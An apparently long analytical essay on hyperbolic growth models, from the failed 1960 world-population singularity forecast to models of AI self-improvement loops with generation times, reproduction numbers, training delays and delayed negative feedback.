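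Dorn's fellow critics objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months it takes to produce a baby. This meant the formula had to fail eventually, but it doesn't require such a short doubling time until 2025, so the objection ruled out only the end of the forecast. Anyone could have calculated a tighter limit in 1960 from that year's birth rate. *News just in*, a mathematician's account of the episode (Hart, 2026), gives the rate as 32 per thousand. At that rate, population could grow by at most 3.2 per cent a year even if nobody died. The formula's growth rate passes 3.2 per cent at the start of 1996, and from then on the formula could stay accurate only if birth rates rose.

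### What the growth rate showed

In the formula, the growth rate is 0.99/(2026.87 - t), which gives 1.6 per cent in 1963, 1.9 per cent in 1975, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then began to decline.

At its peak, the actual growth rate was well above the formula's, and it fell below the formula's only in the mid-1970s. By then population was ahead of the curve, and slower growth took almost 20 years to erase that lead. When Umpleby found population still ahead of schedule in 1987, its growth rate had been falling for 24 years. The growth rate gave an earlier warning than population size, which adds up all past growth and so reacts slowly to a change.

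This warning was not easy to read at first. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 lowered world growth, and part of the 1963 peak was a rebound from it. A few years of decline after such a peak could have been a return to normal. A clearer signal comes from turning the formula round. If population is on the curve, then

t0 = t + 0.99/(growth rate)

should give the same date whenever someone calculates it. The last column of the table does this for the middle of each period. Fast growth in the 1960s pointed to a singularity in 2017, earlier than the authors had forecast. Growth from 1975 to 1990 pointed to 2038, and growth in the 1990s to 2063. From then on the singularity was receding faster than the years were passing, long before the date itself could settle the matter.

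Hart uses a simpler test that needs only the dates at which population passed certain levels. Population took 48 years to go from 2 billion to 4 billion, from 1926 to 1974, and another 48 years to reach 8 billion in 2022. On a hyperbola, the second doubling would have taken about half as long as the first. Population clearly did not follow a hyperbola over this period, but the test could not show this until the second doubling was complete.

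These measures also show when the formula failed. Growth peaked in 1963 and outpaced the formula for roughly another decade, so the date in the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) is somewhat early.

### When hyperbolic growth began and ended

The 1960 fit treated two thousand years as one continuous process. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the record with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found several. Until about 3000 BCE growth was close to exponential, and population took 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. It then accelerated along a curve described by

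dN/dt = N/T + N^2/C

where T is those 2,800 years and C is a constant. This curve has a singularity too, but not until the year 3130. Around 1700 growth became about four times as fast as that curve allowed, and population moved on to a steeper one with a singularity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels.

On this account, hyperbolic growth towards a date near 2026 lasted only about three centuries. Yakovenko's earlier curve gives about 190 million people in the year 1, twice as many as the 1960 formula. The original fit's small error therefore seems partly due to the low estimates of ancient population available at the time.

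The date was also less certain than it appeared from the fit. Yakovenko describes a 2001 study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who used data up to 2000 and tried singularity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three gave an exponent k between 0.88 and 1.14, so a small change in the exponent could move the date by a decade.

Yakovenko describes the slowdown after 2000 by replacing t0 - t in the hyperbola with the square root of (t0 - t)^2 + 32^2. The square root never reaches zero, so the curve peaks instead of going to infinity. The peak in his fit is 8.23 billion people in 2030, while the UN projects about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

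The new curve fits population levels closely from 1700 to 2023, but it fits growth rates much less well. Yakovenko argues that growth had to stop accelerating once its timescale approached a human lifetime. His formula caps growth at about 1.6 per cent a year, but actual growth reached 2.3 per cent in 1963. The UN's figure of 8.3 billion for 2026 is also slightly above his peak, although the World Bank data he used run a little lower than the UN's. Both results count against a peak as early as 2030. The formula always places the peak at the date of the singularity it replaces, so that date was not an independent finding.

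### The feedback that the data could not show

Growth slowed because fertility fell. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". Women had about five children on average in 1960 and now have about 2.2, and the birth rate has halved from 32 to 16 per thousand. This is almost exactly the change that the population servo required, though nobody set a target for the world's population and steered towards it. IBTimes UK lists easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the growth of cities among the causes.

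The fall in fertility counts as negative feedback to the extent that population growth caused it. This would be the case if a larger population produced more technology and higher incomes, which led people to want smaller families. If contraception or women's education spread for unrelated reasons, the cause was external. Both probably contributed. Feedback of this kind is also delayed, because the large generations born before fertility fell go on to have children of their own, and population keeps rising in the meantime.

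The 24 estimates could not have shown any of this, because they end before the growth rate peaked and each is a total for the whole world. Fertility had already dropped steeply in western Europe and North America by the 1930s, but falling death rates elsewhere more than offset its effect on the world total. The drop was a warning, visible in separate birth and death figures for each country but lost in the total.

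Even with the slowdown in view, the total is a poor guide to its cause. A post titled *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* multiplies the 1960 growth equation by

1 - (N/M)^μ

where M is a maximum population and μ sets how abruptly the limit takes effect. The singularity disappears, and the post reports that several choices of the constants give a reasonable fit. In this equation crowding stops growth. The same totals are compatible with a ceiling on numbers, as here, and with parents choosing smaller families on a planet that could feed more people.

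### From population to output

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, population growth is hyperbolic because more people produce more ideas. Kremer supported this with evidence that did not depend on fitting a curve to world totals. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several human populations for about ten thousand years. When Europeans reconnected them after 1492, the most populous region, Eurasia with Africa, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania in order of size. The model predicts this order, but four cases are weak evidence, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and livestock.

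Kremer also addressed the slowdown in a fuller version of his model, where population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls once they are rich. Technology can then keep improving while population levels off. Falling fertility is a negative feedback in this version because technological growth causes it.

Output might keep accelerating even when population does not. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. The model is stochastic, so it produces a range of possible dates for output becoming infinite, with a median of 2047. A good or bad century changes the level of output, which affects all later growth, so random shocks build up. In the 1960 fit, by contrast, errors only scattered the estimates around a fixed curve.

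This treats chance better, but the range still assumes that the same growth law holds throughout. Slowing growth is a warning sign for output, as it was for population. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and about 3 per cent a year in the 2010s, and Roodman found that recent growth was slower than his model predicted. He also tried a variant in which production uses up natural resources, and in that variant an explosion of output can end in collapse.

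Alexander attributes the slowdown to a break in the feedback loop. For most of history, extra output fed more people, some of whom had new ideas. In the twentieth century, extra output stopped leading to more births. AI could restore the loop, because money can buy computers that do research without a larger population. The SSC Podcast version of the essay (2019) is labelled "very speculative" and credits most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

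In Jones's equation, restoring the link between output and research is necessary for this kind of explosion, but not sufficient. If a fixed share of output pays for AI researchers, and output rises in proportion to technology, A, then research labour also rises in proportion to A. The exponent is again r = 1 + λ - β, so the restored loop has a singularity only if λ is larger than β.

The failure of the population forecast is weak evidence about the values of λ and β, because it came from decisions about family size that have no direct counterpart in computing. But it refutes a common argument for extrapolating any such loop, which is that a curve with a long and accurate record will probably stay accurate until its predicted date. The failure also suggests watching whether extra income continues to fund more AI research. Population growth slowed when people stopped having more children as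 their incomes rose, and an AI loop would weaken in a similar way if companies and governments stopped spending extra income on more research.

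## Adding delay to the self-improvement loop

The growth law dA/dt = kA^r leaves out delay. In AI research, people or AI systems have to find an improvement, test it, train a new model with it and start using that model before the improvement can help find the next one. The generation time is how long one pass through this loop takes. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions, where it means the average time between one birth, infection or fission and those it leads to.

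Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that most recent models of AI feedback have neglected generation time. When models include it, a singularity becomes much harder to get, though growth can still be extremely fast.

### Ord's theorem

Suppose A changes only at the end of each trip round the loop. Let A_n be its level after n trips, and let T_n be the time the nth trip takes. Taking all the gains to be positive, A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold:

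1. The generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... add up to a finite total.
2. The gains (A_1 - A_0) + (A_2 - A_1) + ... add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many trips around the loop finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total. If the generation times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many trips finish within a finite time, and A exceeds every finite level before that time ends.

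With a fixed generation time, larger gains cannot produce a singularity. Suppose each trip around the loop takes half a year and squares A, which starts at 2. A is then 4 after half a year, 16 after a year and 256 after 18 months. After five years it has 309 digits, but it is still finite because only ten trips have taken place. A singularity requires infinitely many trips before a finite date, which is possible only if the trips keep getting shorter.

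Trips that keep getting shorter can produce a singularity even when the gains are small. If the trips take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, and each adds 1 to A, A passes every level before the end of the first year.

However, the generation time has to fall fast enough for the total time to be finite. If successive trips take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total has no upper bound. If the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, at about 100.6 years. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, approached the exact boundary between these two cases in models without delay, by multiplying ever more nested logarithms together. The integral test gives the same boundary for f(A). A steady percentage cut is more than enough. If the first trip takes a year and each later trip is 10 per cent shorter than the one before, infinitely many trips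 take ten years.

Ord illustrates how sharp the boundary is with two loops. In the first, the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity. Yet if A starts at 1, it reaches a 620-digit number in just over two years in the first loop. In the second, A is only about 500 after a century, seven months before it becomes infinite. So whether a curve has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it grows over any period that matters.

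Generation time also differs from doubling time, which depends on both the length of the trip and the size of the gain. In the squaring example, the first trip doubles A once, the second doubles it twice and the third four times. The average doubling time therefore falls from 6 months to 3 months to 6 weeks, as it would on the way to a singularity. But A spends 6 months at each of these doubling times, so it can't complete infinitely many doublings in a finite time.

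### Solomonoff's doublings with a floor

Solomonoff expected computing costs to halve every two years instead of every four once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. In Ord's simpler version, AI does the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third takes 0.5 years, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after 4 years. Each trip around the loop produces exactly one doubling, so generation time and doubling time are the same here.

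Now suppose that no doubling can take less than some minimum time. The table counts only completed doublings, starting from a speed of 1.

| Minimum doubling time | Year 3 | Year 3.75 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 16 | infinite | – |
| 0.25 years | 4 | 16 | 32 | 512 |
| 0.5 years | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 1 year | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

With a floor of 0.25 years on the doubling time, speed follows the singular curve exactly for four doublings. After that it grows exponentially, 16-fold a year, and never reaches a singularity.

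Ord expects something similar to happen in AI research, because generation times seem very unlikely to fall all the way to zero. He describes a plausible course in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI does more and more of the work and shortens the generation time. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine pace.
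4. Capability approaches some limit and saturates, which means that growth slows and the curve flattens.

A hyperbola could fit much of the second phase well and still give a date for infinite capability, even though capability never becomes infinite. The third phase is exponential only if each trip around the loop raises capability by the same percentage. If each trip added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If the percentage kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential even with the generation time at its minimum.

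Ord also warns that the absence of a singularity should not be reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and never accelerated it again, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev's test of whether small gains amplify themselves comes from a stability model, which follows what happens to a small disturbance. Let x be AI's capability at research, on a logarithmic scale where equal steps are equal percentage cuts in the cost of a fixed set of research tasks. Then

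dx/dt = b f(x(t)) e^Φ(x(t-τ))

Here b is the underlying pace of research, and f(x) is how productive direct research still is at level x. The last factor is the help that AI gives. It depends on capability at time t - τ, because an improvement takes a time τ, called the generation time, to lead to better research tools.

Three quantities determine what happens to a small improvement:

- **Gain, a.** This is the percentage by which research would speed up for each small step in x if every AI contribution found its way into later systems.
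- **Closure, χ.** This is the fraction of that gain, between 0 and 1, that survives testing, integration and deployment. It does not measure autonomy. A company where people check AI's work quickly can have high closure, while a fully automated workflow has low closure if most of its output fails the tests.
- **Hardening, σ.** This is the percentage by which direct research becomes less productive for each small step in x. It is the negative feedback in the model.

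Suppose capability is rising at speed v, and a lucky discovery puts it slightly ahead of where it would have been. Call this lead ξ. Being ahead makes the next advance harder, which lowers the speed by vσξ. The lead from one delay ago, meanwhile, now helps with research and raises the speed by vχa times that earlier lead. For small leads,

dξ/dt = -vσξ(t) + vχaξ(t-τ)

This step is called linearisation, because it replaces the curves in the original equation with straight-line approximations. If the lead stays roughly constant, the second term is larger than the first whenever χa is larger than σ. Burtsev's reproduction number is the ratio of the two:

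R = χa/σ

R is the loop gain, the size of a small change after one pass through the loop divided by its size at the start. With a gain of 3, closure of 0.6 and hardening of 1.2, R is 1.5 and small improvements grow with each pass. If slow testing cut closure to 0.3, R would fall to 0.75 and small improvements would die away.

Burtsev's model is therefore unstable when R is above 1, meaning that small disturbances grow. The delay does not change this threshold, because it slows the help without reducing it. Delay would matter more in the hardening term, since negative feedback that acts late can cause oscillation.

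More research effort alone does not change R. If extra staff and computing double v, both terms in the equation double, and their ratio stays the same. Progress is faster, and small improvements grow or die away sooner. Extra computing can still raise R indirectly, for instance by clearing a queue of experiments so that more of AI's ideas get tested. Faster progress can also lower R, because research reaches the harder problems sooner.

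There is also a limit to how fast amplification can go. Suppose the lead grows as e^(st), where s is its growth rate. Substituting this into the linearised equation and dividing by vσ gives

1 + s/(vσ) = R e^(-sτ)

If s is positive, the left side is above 1, so the right side must be too. This requires

s < ln(R)/τ

With R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the limit on s is about 0.81 a year. At that limit, a lead grows 2.25-fold annually (1.5 × 1.5), because a half-year loop can return an improvement only twice a year. Raising vσ from 0.1 to 1 a year increases s from 0.05 to 0.29, and two more tenfold increases raise it to 0.68 and then 0.80. Beyond that, almost the only ways to amplify improvements faster are to raise R or shorten the delay.

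### The scenarios

Burtsev runs the full equation with a half-year delay and a range of gains. Capability, x, again runs from 0 towards a limit of 1. He labels x = 0.5 artificial general intelligence and x = 0.8 artificial superintelligence. Closure rises from 0.5 towards 1 as capability grows. The last column shows the highest value R reaches.

| Gain | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 | Interval in years | Peak R |
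|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 | 5.3 |

The interval between the two thresholds falls from 72 years to 0.45. Burtsev stresses that this is an illustration of the model, not a forecast. He chose the gains to produce different kinds of behaviour, and no direct measurements constrain them or the hardening. He set the 24 years in the first row by assuming that AI without feedback would reach the first threshold in 2050, in line with expert surveys. He also chose the positions of both thresholds himself.

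The pattern across the rows is more informative than the dates. With a gain of 0.5, R never comes close to 1, but feedback still brings the second threshold forward by 22 years because improvements help later research even if each one's effects eventually die away. With a gain of 3, R is above 1 only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30, well before either threshold, and the interval shrinks to about 12 years. A large acceleration therefore doesn't require R above 1, and a period with R above 1 can end long before the largest effects appear.

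The last row needs more caution because its interval of 0.45 years is shorter than the half-year delay. Nothing discovered after the first threshold can help research before capability passes the second, so the whole transition depends on help from AI systems below the first threshold.

The row also leaves out hardware. In a separate illustration, Burtsev assumes that the second threshold needs 100 times as much computing power as the first, and that available computing power grows by about 28 per cent a year. Developers could then make the transition in 0.45 years only if they already had nearly 90 times the computing power needed for the first threshold when they crossed it.

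None of the scenarios could have had a singularity, whatever the delay or gain, because Burtsev's f(x) = (1 - x)^2 falls to zero at x = 1 and capability can never pass that limit. The scenarios show how fast AI might approach a ceiling, but they aren't evidence about whether one exists, because the model assumes it.

### Where the two models meet

Burtsev's equation also allows a singularity if the finite limit goes. Suppose instead that gain, closure and hardening stay constant, and write capability on an ordinary scale as A = e^x. The equation becomes

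dA/dt = bA(t)^(1-σ) A(t-τ)^(χa)

This is Jones's equation with AI doing the research and a delay before its improvements take effect. The hardening parameter σ corresponds to Jones's β, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find, and χa corresponds to his λ, the response of progress to more research labour. R is therefore λ/β.

With no delay, the exponent on A is 1 + λ - β as before, so there is a singularity when R is above 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that any fixed delay removes the singularity, whatever the value of R. Within any period shorter than the delay, the help from AI depends only on values that A reached before the period began. That help is therefore finite, and the other factor, A^(1-β), is too weak to cause a singularity by itself. The same reasoning applies to every later period.

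If R is above 1, growth is still doubly exponential. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by R over each delay. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, R is 1.2, so a delay of half a year makes the logarithm grow by 44 per cent a year. Once growth settles into this pattern, a level of 1 million would become about 400 million after one year and nearly 3 trillion after two. The paper also adds random shocks to the equation. It proves that A still stays finite at every date, but it does not prove that growth keeps the same pace.

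R determines whether small improvements grow from one trip around the loop to the next. Whether growth can reach infinity also depends on whether the generation time shrinks fast enough. An R above 1 is therefore evidence for a singularity only in a model that assumes there is no delay or lets the delay shrink to zero.

Ord's theorem works with any list of generation times and gains, so a trip around the loop can take half as long and still deliver the same gain. In Burtsev's equation, by contrast, progress accumulates over time, so a shorter delay leaves less time for new work on each trip. If the trips take 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, and the gains shrink in the same proportion, A rises in a straight line and gains only 2 units in two years. Shortening the loop produces a singularity only if each trip still delivers enough gain. This is more plausible when faster computers shorten every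 experiment than when a company releases new models more often with less work in each.

### Whether the generation time can shrink

Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025. The research group Forethought argued in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that this delay would not stop AI research from accelerating, because developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If a new algorithm halves the computation a model needs, developers can train an equally good model in half the time instead of training a better one.

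Forethought estimated that, without retraining, AI software would have to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of improvement doubled. With retraining, it would take six doublings. The first five double the pace of research, and the sixth halves the training time. In terms of Ord's theorem, each doubling takes about 13 per cent less time than the last without retraining and 11 per cent less with it. If the first doubling takes a month, the infinite series takes 7.7 months without retraining and 9.2 months with it, about a fifth longer.

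The effect is larger when acceleration is stronger or more sudden. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining makes the series take about 70 per cent longer. Forethought also simulated full automation arriving while training runs still took 100 days. In a typical case, software then took about 16 months to reach infinity, versus 5 months if improvements took effect at once. It took 10 months when training runs started at 30 days.

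These results show that retraining need not prevent acceleration, but they do not overturn Ord's objection, because training time reaches zero in the calculation with six doublings, and the simulation treats retraining as a continuous process with no minimum time. Forethought notes that the argument requires developers to split training across enough machines.

The length of the minimum doubling time matters more than whether there is a minimum. In the series where the first doubling takes a month and the time halves after every six doublings, a one-week minimum takes effect after software efficiency has risen about 6,000-fold, and a one-day minimum after it has risen about 700-million-fold. Some other limit might well stop growth before efficiency rises that far, in which case the singular curve would have described almost the whole rise.

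The economist Philip Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a floor should exist because some steps in research have to follow others. A training run, for example, consists of calculations that need the results of earlier ones. More computing power lets a company run more experiments at once, but finishing one experiment sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips. His other example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test changes, probably several times.

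Trammell argues that the floor could fall, because better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory, would let the engineers do more of the testing at once. He therefore adds the technology for working in parallel to the usual growth model, which gives three possible results. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour and computing, the model still predicts the usual explosion. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

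The disagreement between Ord and modellers who predict a singularity is therefore about how the floor moves as technology improves. Ord expects it to stay above zero, which is reasonable, since every experiment takes some time. But he does not estimate where the floor is, and without an estimate we cannot use his theorem to work out how much growth would come first.

### Loops of different lengths

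AI research also has more than one generation time. Ord's examples range from seconds, for an AI agent that rewrites the software around it, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) groups the loops into software, chip technology and chip production. The main delay in software is training a new model, which takes months, although changes made after training are much faster. Factories can begin to print a new chip design within weeks, but they might need a year to print as many chips as already exist. A new chip factory takes years to build.

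Adding a second loop to Burtsev's equation shows that the overall pace depends on the strength of each loop as well as its speed. Suppose a fast loop takes 0.1 years, a slow one takes 2 years, and their reproduction numbers add up to 1.5, so small improvements amplify themselves. If the fast loop contributes 1.2 and the slow one 0.3, a small lead can grow at a rate of up to 1.89 a year. If the fast loop contributes 0.5 and the slow one 1.0, the limit is only 0.33 a year. The fast loop sets the pace only when its own reproduction number is above 1.

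Ord doubts that the very fastest loops are strong enough. An agent that keeps rewriting the software around its model may find some improvements, but it will probably soon run out of them if the model itself doesn't change. Davidson and colleagues estimate a roughly 50 per cent chance that the whole software loop could sustain acceleration without better chips, though they call this figure very rough.

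They also argue that the slowest steps need not hold back the rest. Many slow steps, such as basic research on materials, contribute only a small part of the total progress. AI will also probably automate the faster loops first, and the resulting progress could then shorten the slower ones. This second argument works only if the fast loops keep going long enough to change the slow ones. Davidson and colleagues allow for the possibility that they won't. In one of their scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and further acceleration has to wait for chips and factories.

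As a theoretical limit, they suggest that the computing power effectively available for training might eventually double every day or so. That is about 100 times the pace of recent years and would mean a thousandfold increase roughly every ten days. Doubling time would still have a minimum, so Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity as long as each trip around the loop brought no more than a fixed number of doublings.

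### Laboratories that feed one another

Ord and Forethought treat AI research as one system, although much of it happens in competing laboratories that read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and use one another's tools. Burtsev therefore extends the reproduction number to a table in which each entry gives the effect of one laboratory's improvements on its own research or on another laboratory's.

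Suppose each of three laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and 0.2 from the work of each of the other two. If a laboratory worked alone, a small improvement there would die away. But if all three have a lead of 1, each has a lead of 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 after the next trip around the loop, and the leads keep growing. For unequal laboratories, the corresponding number is the spectral radius of the table of reproduction numbers, the factor by which improvements eventually grow on each trip. Burtsev proves that, without delays, small improvements amplify themselves when the spectral radius is above 1.

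He then compares three imagined networks. Effort is relative to his earlier scenarios, and the times show when the first laboratory or bloc crosses each threshold.

| Network | Effort | Delay in years | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.40 | 16.53 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.75 | 12.58 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 8.97 | 13.42 |

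Open exchange has the least effort but the shortest interval between thresholds, 2.8 years. Global competition reaches the first threshold soonest but takes another 4.4 years to reach the second. The comparison shows that sharing can matter more than effort. It doesn't show how much sharing matters in reality, because effort, delay and the strength of the links all change from row to row, and Burtsev chose every value for illustration.

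The calculation also adds up the help from different laboratories as if their discoveries never overlapped. Trammell points out that a second copy of the same idea is worth almost nothing. Laboratories that pursue similar methods will often find the same improvements, so the network's true reproduction number is lower than the table implies. Even so, a company that measures only its own loop and finds a number below 1 has not shown that the industry's number is below 1.

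## Checking for oscillation and breakdown when negative feedback acts late

The delays considered so far slow the positive feedback. Late negative feedback has different effects, which matter for a common engineering objection to singularity models. The objection is that a system with strong positive feedback resonates until it breaks. *The Magic of Feedback*, an essay on electronics and ecology, comes close to this when it argues that positive feedback "blows itself up and fails to sustain". If the objection were right, AI progress would swing up and down before it ran away, and the swings would serve as a warning.

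The objection is right that something will stop the growth, but it conflates instability, resonance and breakdown, which have different causes and can occur separately.

### Instability, resonance and breakdown

A system is unstable if small disturbances grow instead of dying out. A pencil balanced on its point is unstable, but it falls over without swinging back and forth. Resonance is an unusually large response to a repeated push near a system's own frequency of oscillation. A child's swing resonates when a parent pushes in time with it, but it is stable and comes to rest when the pushing stops. Breakdown occurs when a part fails or the system reaches a limit, so that the equation that described the system no longer applies. This can happen without oscillation, as when an overloaded rope snaps.

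The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 because the twisting of its deck changed the force of the wind on it, and that force made the next twist larger. The instability happened to take the form of an oscillation, which grew until the bridge broke. The collapse is often used to illustrate resonance, but the wind was steady that day, with no gusts in time with the bridge.

A simple positive loop does not oscillate. If dy/dt = gy and g is above 0, a disturbance y grows as e^(gt) and never changes sign. A delay does not change this. Burtsev proves that when the reproduction number is above 1, his delayed equation has a solution that grows as a plain exponential. No oscillating solution grows as fast, so a laboratory's small lead grows and does not become a deficit.

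### Loop gain in a microphone and loudspeaker

Suppose a microphone picks up a sound of strength 1 and the loudspeaker returns it to the microphone at strength g. The returned sound goes round again and comes back at g^2, then g^3 and so on. As long as the loop gain g is below 1, the total is

1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + ... = 1/(1 - g)

A loop gain g of 0.5 doubles the sound, 0.9 makes it ten times as strong, and 0.99 a hundred times. Positive feedback with g below 1 therefore amplifies the sound without running away. If g is above 1, the sum is infinite and the formula no longer applies. The sound grows until the amplifier saturates, or approaches its maximum power. Extra input then adds less and less output, until g falls to 1 and the sound settles into a steady howl.

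The howl has a pitch because sound takes time to travel. If the loudspeaker is 3.4 metres from the microphone, the sound arrives about a hundredth of a second late. A tone that vibrates 100 times a second has completed exactly one cycle by then, so it reinforces itself. A tone at 50 vibrations a second has completed half a cycle, so it partly cancels itself and the total becomes 1/(1 + g). With a loop gain g of 0.9, the loop makes the first tone ten times stronger and cuts the second roughly in half. This is resonance, which occurs while the loop gain is still below 1. Above 1, the howl continues without outside sound, which makes it an instability.

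Sound already swings above and below normal air pressure, and the loop amplifies some of those swings. AI capability has no such swing for a positive loop to amplify. A closer electronic comparison, also in *The Magic of Feedback*, is an amplifier whose output voltage feeds back to the input that raises it. The feedback is extremely strong, yet the amplifier neither oscillates nor breaks. A trace of electrical noise drives the output to the limit of its power supply, say 5 volts, and the output stays there.

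### What a late correction does

Oscillation needs something more than a simple positive loop, and late negative feedback is enough. Someone adjusting a shower feels the effect of each turn of the tap only after the water has travelled through the pipe. Let y be the difference between the actual and the desired temperature, T the delay and c the strength of the correction:

dy/dt = -c y(t - T)

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the standard result, which depends only on the product cT:

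- **cT up to 1/e (about 0.37).** The temperature returns smoothly to the target.
- **cT between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57).** The temperature overshoots and swings back and forth, but the swings die out.
- **cT above π/2.** Each swing is larger than the last.

With a 5-second delay, a bather who corrects 5 per cent of the error per second (cT = 0.25) brings the water smoothly back to the right temperature. At 20 per cent (cT = 1), the temperature overshoots before settling, and at 40 per cent (cT = 2), it swings between too hot and too cold by a growing margin.

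Substituting a trial solution into the equation gives each threshold. A smooth return has the form y = e^(-st), which satisfies the equation only if cT = sT e^(-sT). The right-hand side is never larger than 1/e, so no smooth return exists when cT is above 1/e. A steady swing has the form y = cos(ωt), with slope -ω sin(ωt). If the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that ωT = π/2, the correction is -c cos(ωt - π/2), or -c sin(ωt). The slope equals the correction when c = ω, which gives cT = π/2, and each full swing then takes four delays.

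This equation contains no positive feedback at all. The instability comes entirely from a correction that is too strong for its delay.

Growth towards a limit behaves in a similar way when the limit acts late. The delayed logistic equation is

dN/dt = aN(t)(1 - N(t - T)/K)

where K is the limit and a is the growth rate far below it. Close to the limit, the distance y = N - K follows the shower equation with c = a. Faster growth therefore also means a stronger correction. *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation Analysis of the Delay Logistic Equation* (2012) confirms that lasting cycles begin at aT = π/2. With a delay of two years, the results are:

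| Growth rate a, per year | aT | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | N rises smoothly to the limit |
| 0.5 | 1 | N peaks 28 per cent above the limit, dips 13 per cent below it and settles |
| 1 | 2 | N cycles between about 7 and 290 per cent of the limit, every 8.8 years |

The cycles in the last row stop growing because N cannot fall below zero and the approximation only holds near K. *Delay equations in biology* finds the same kind of cycling with a growth rate of 2 and a delay of 1, which have the same product.

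### Growth that outruns its response

A response that works on slow growth can fail on faster growth even if nothing about the response has changed. Suppose people want to hold some quantity at a chosen level, and that a small deviation y from that level would grow at a rate g if they left it alone. Their response acts after a delay:

dy/dt = gy(t) - cy(t - T)

The response is too weak if c is below g, and it causes growing oscillations if c is too large. With a delay of one year and g = 0.5, any c between 0.5 and about 1.27 works. At g = 0.9, the range shrinks to between 0.9 and about 1.05, and at g = 1 and above, no value of c works. In general, a response proportional to the last known deviation can stabilise the level only if gT is below 1, so the delay T must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times of the deviation.

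In the hyperbolic case dA/dt = A^2, the condition gT < 1 sets a deadline. At level A, a small deviation grows at a rate g = 2A and the singularity is 1/A away, so the time left must be more than twice the delay T. If people took two years to respond, they would have to stop the rise more than four years before the singularity date. After that, they could not hold A steady with this kind of response, however forceful.

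*The Singularity Has a Distribution* proves that a fixed delay in the positive feedback loop removes the singularity from one model of AI research. A fixed delay in the negative loop has the opposite effect, making growth harder to control. A response can cope with a longer delay if it acts on a forecast of the deviation instead of the last measurement, but how well this works depends on the forecast's accuracy.

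### Chain reactions

Fermi's nuclear pile had positive feedback slow enough to control. Its neutron count doubled only every two minutes because a few of the neutrons arrived late. Yudkowsky explains that about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons from fission come from the later decay of short-lived fission products. The rest, called prompt neutrons, come out at once. The prompt neutrons alone gave a multiplication factor of 0.9946, against 1.0006 for all the neutrons together, so the reaction could not grow without the late ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had given 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, and nobody could have moved a control rod in time.

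Most reactors also have negative feedback that needs no operator. As the fuel heats up, a smaller share of the neutrons cause fission, and the factor falls. Operators of some research reactors deliberately push the prompt factor above 1. Power shoots up, but the heating fuel ends the burst within a fraction of a second, without damage or growing oscillation. The reactor can survive such strong positive feedback because the negative feedback acts almost immediately.

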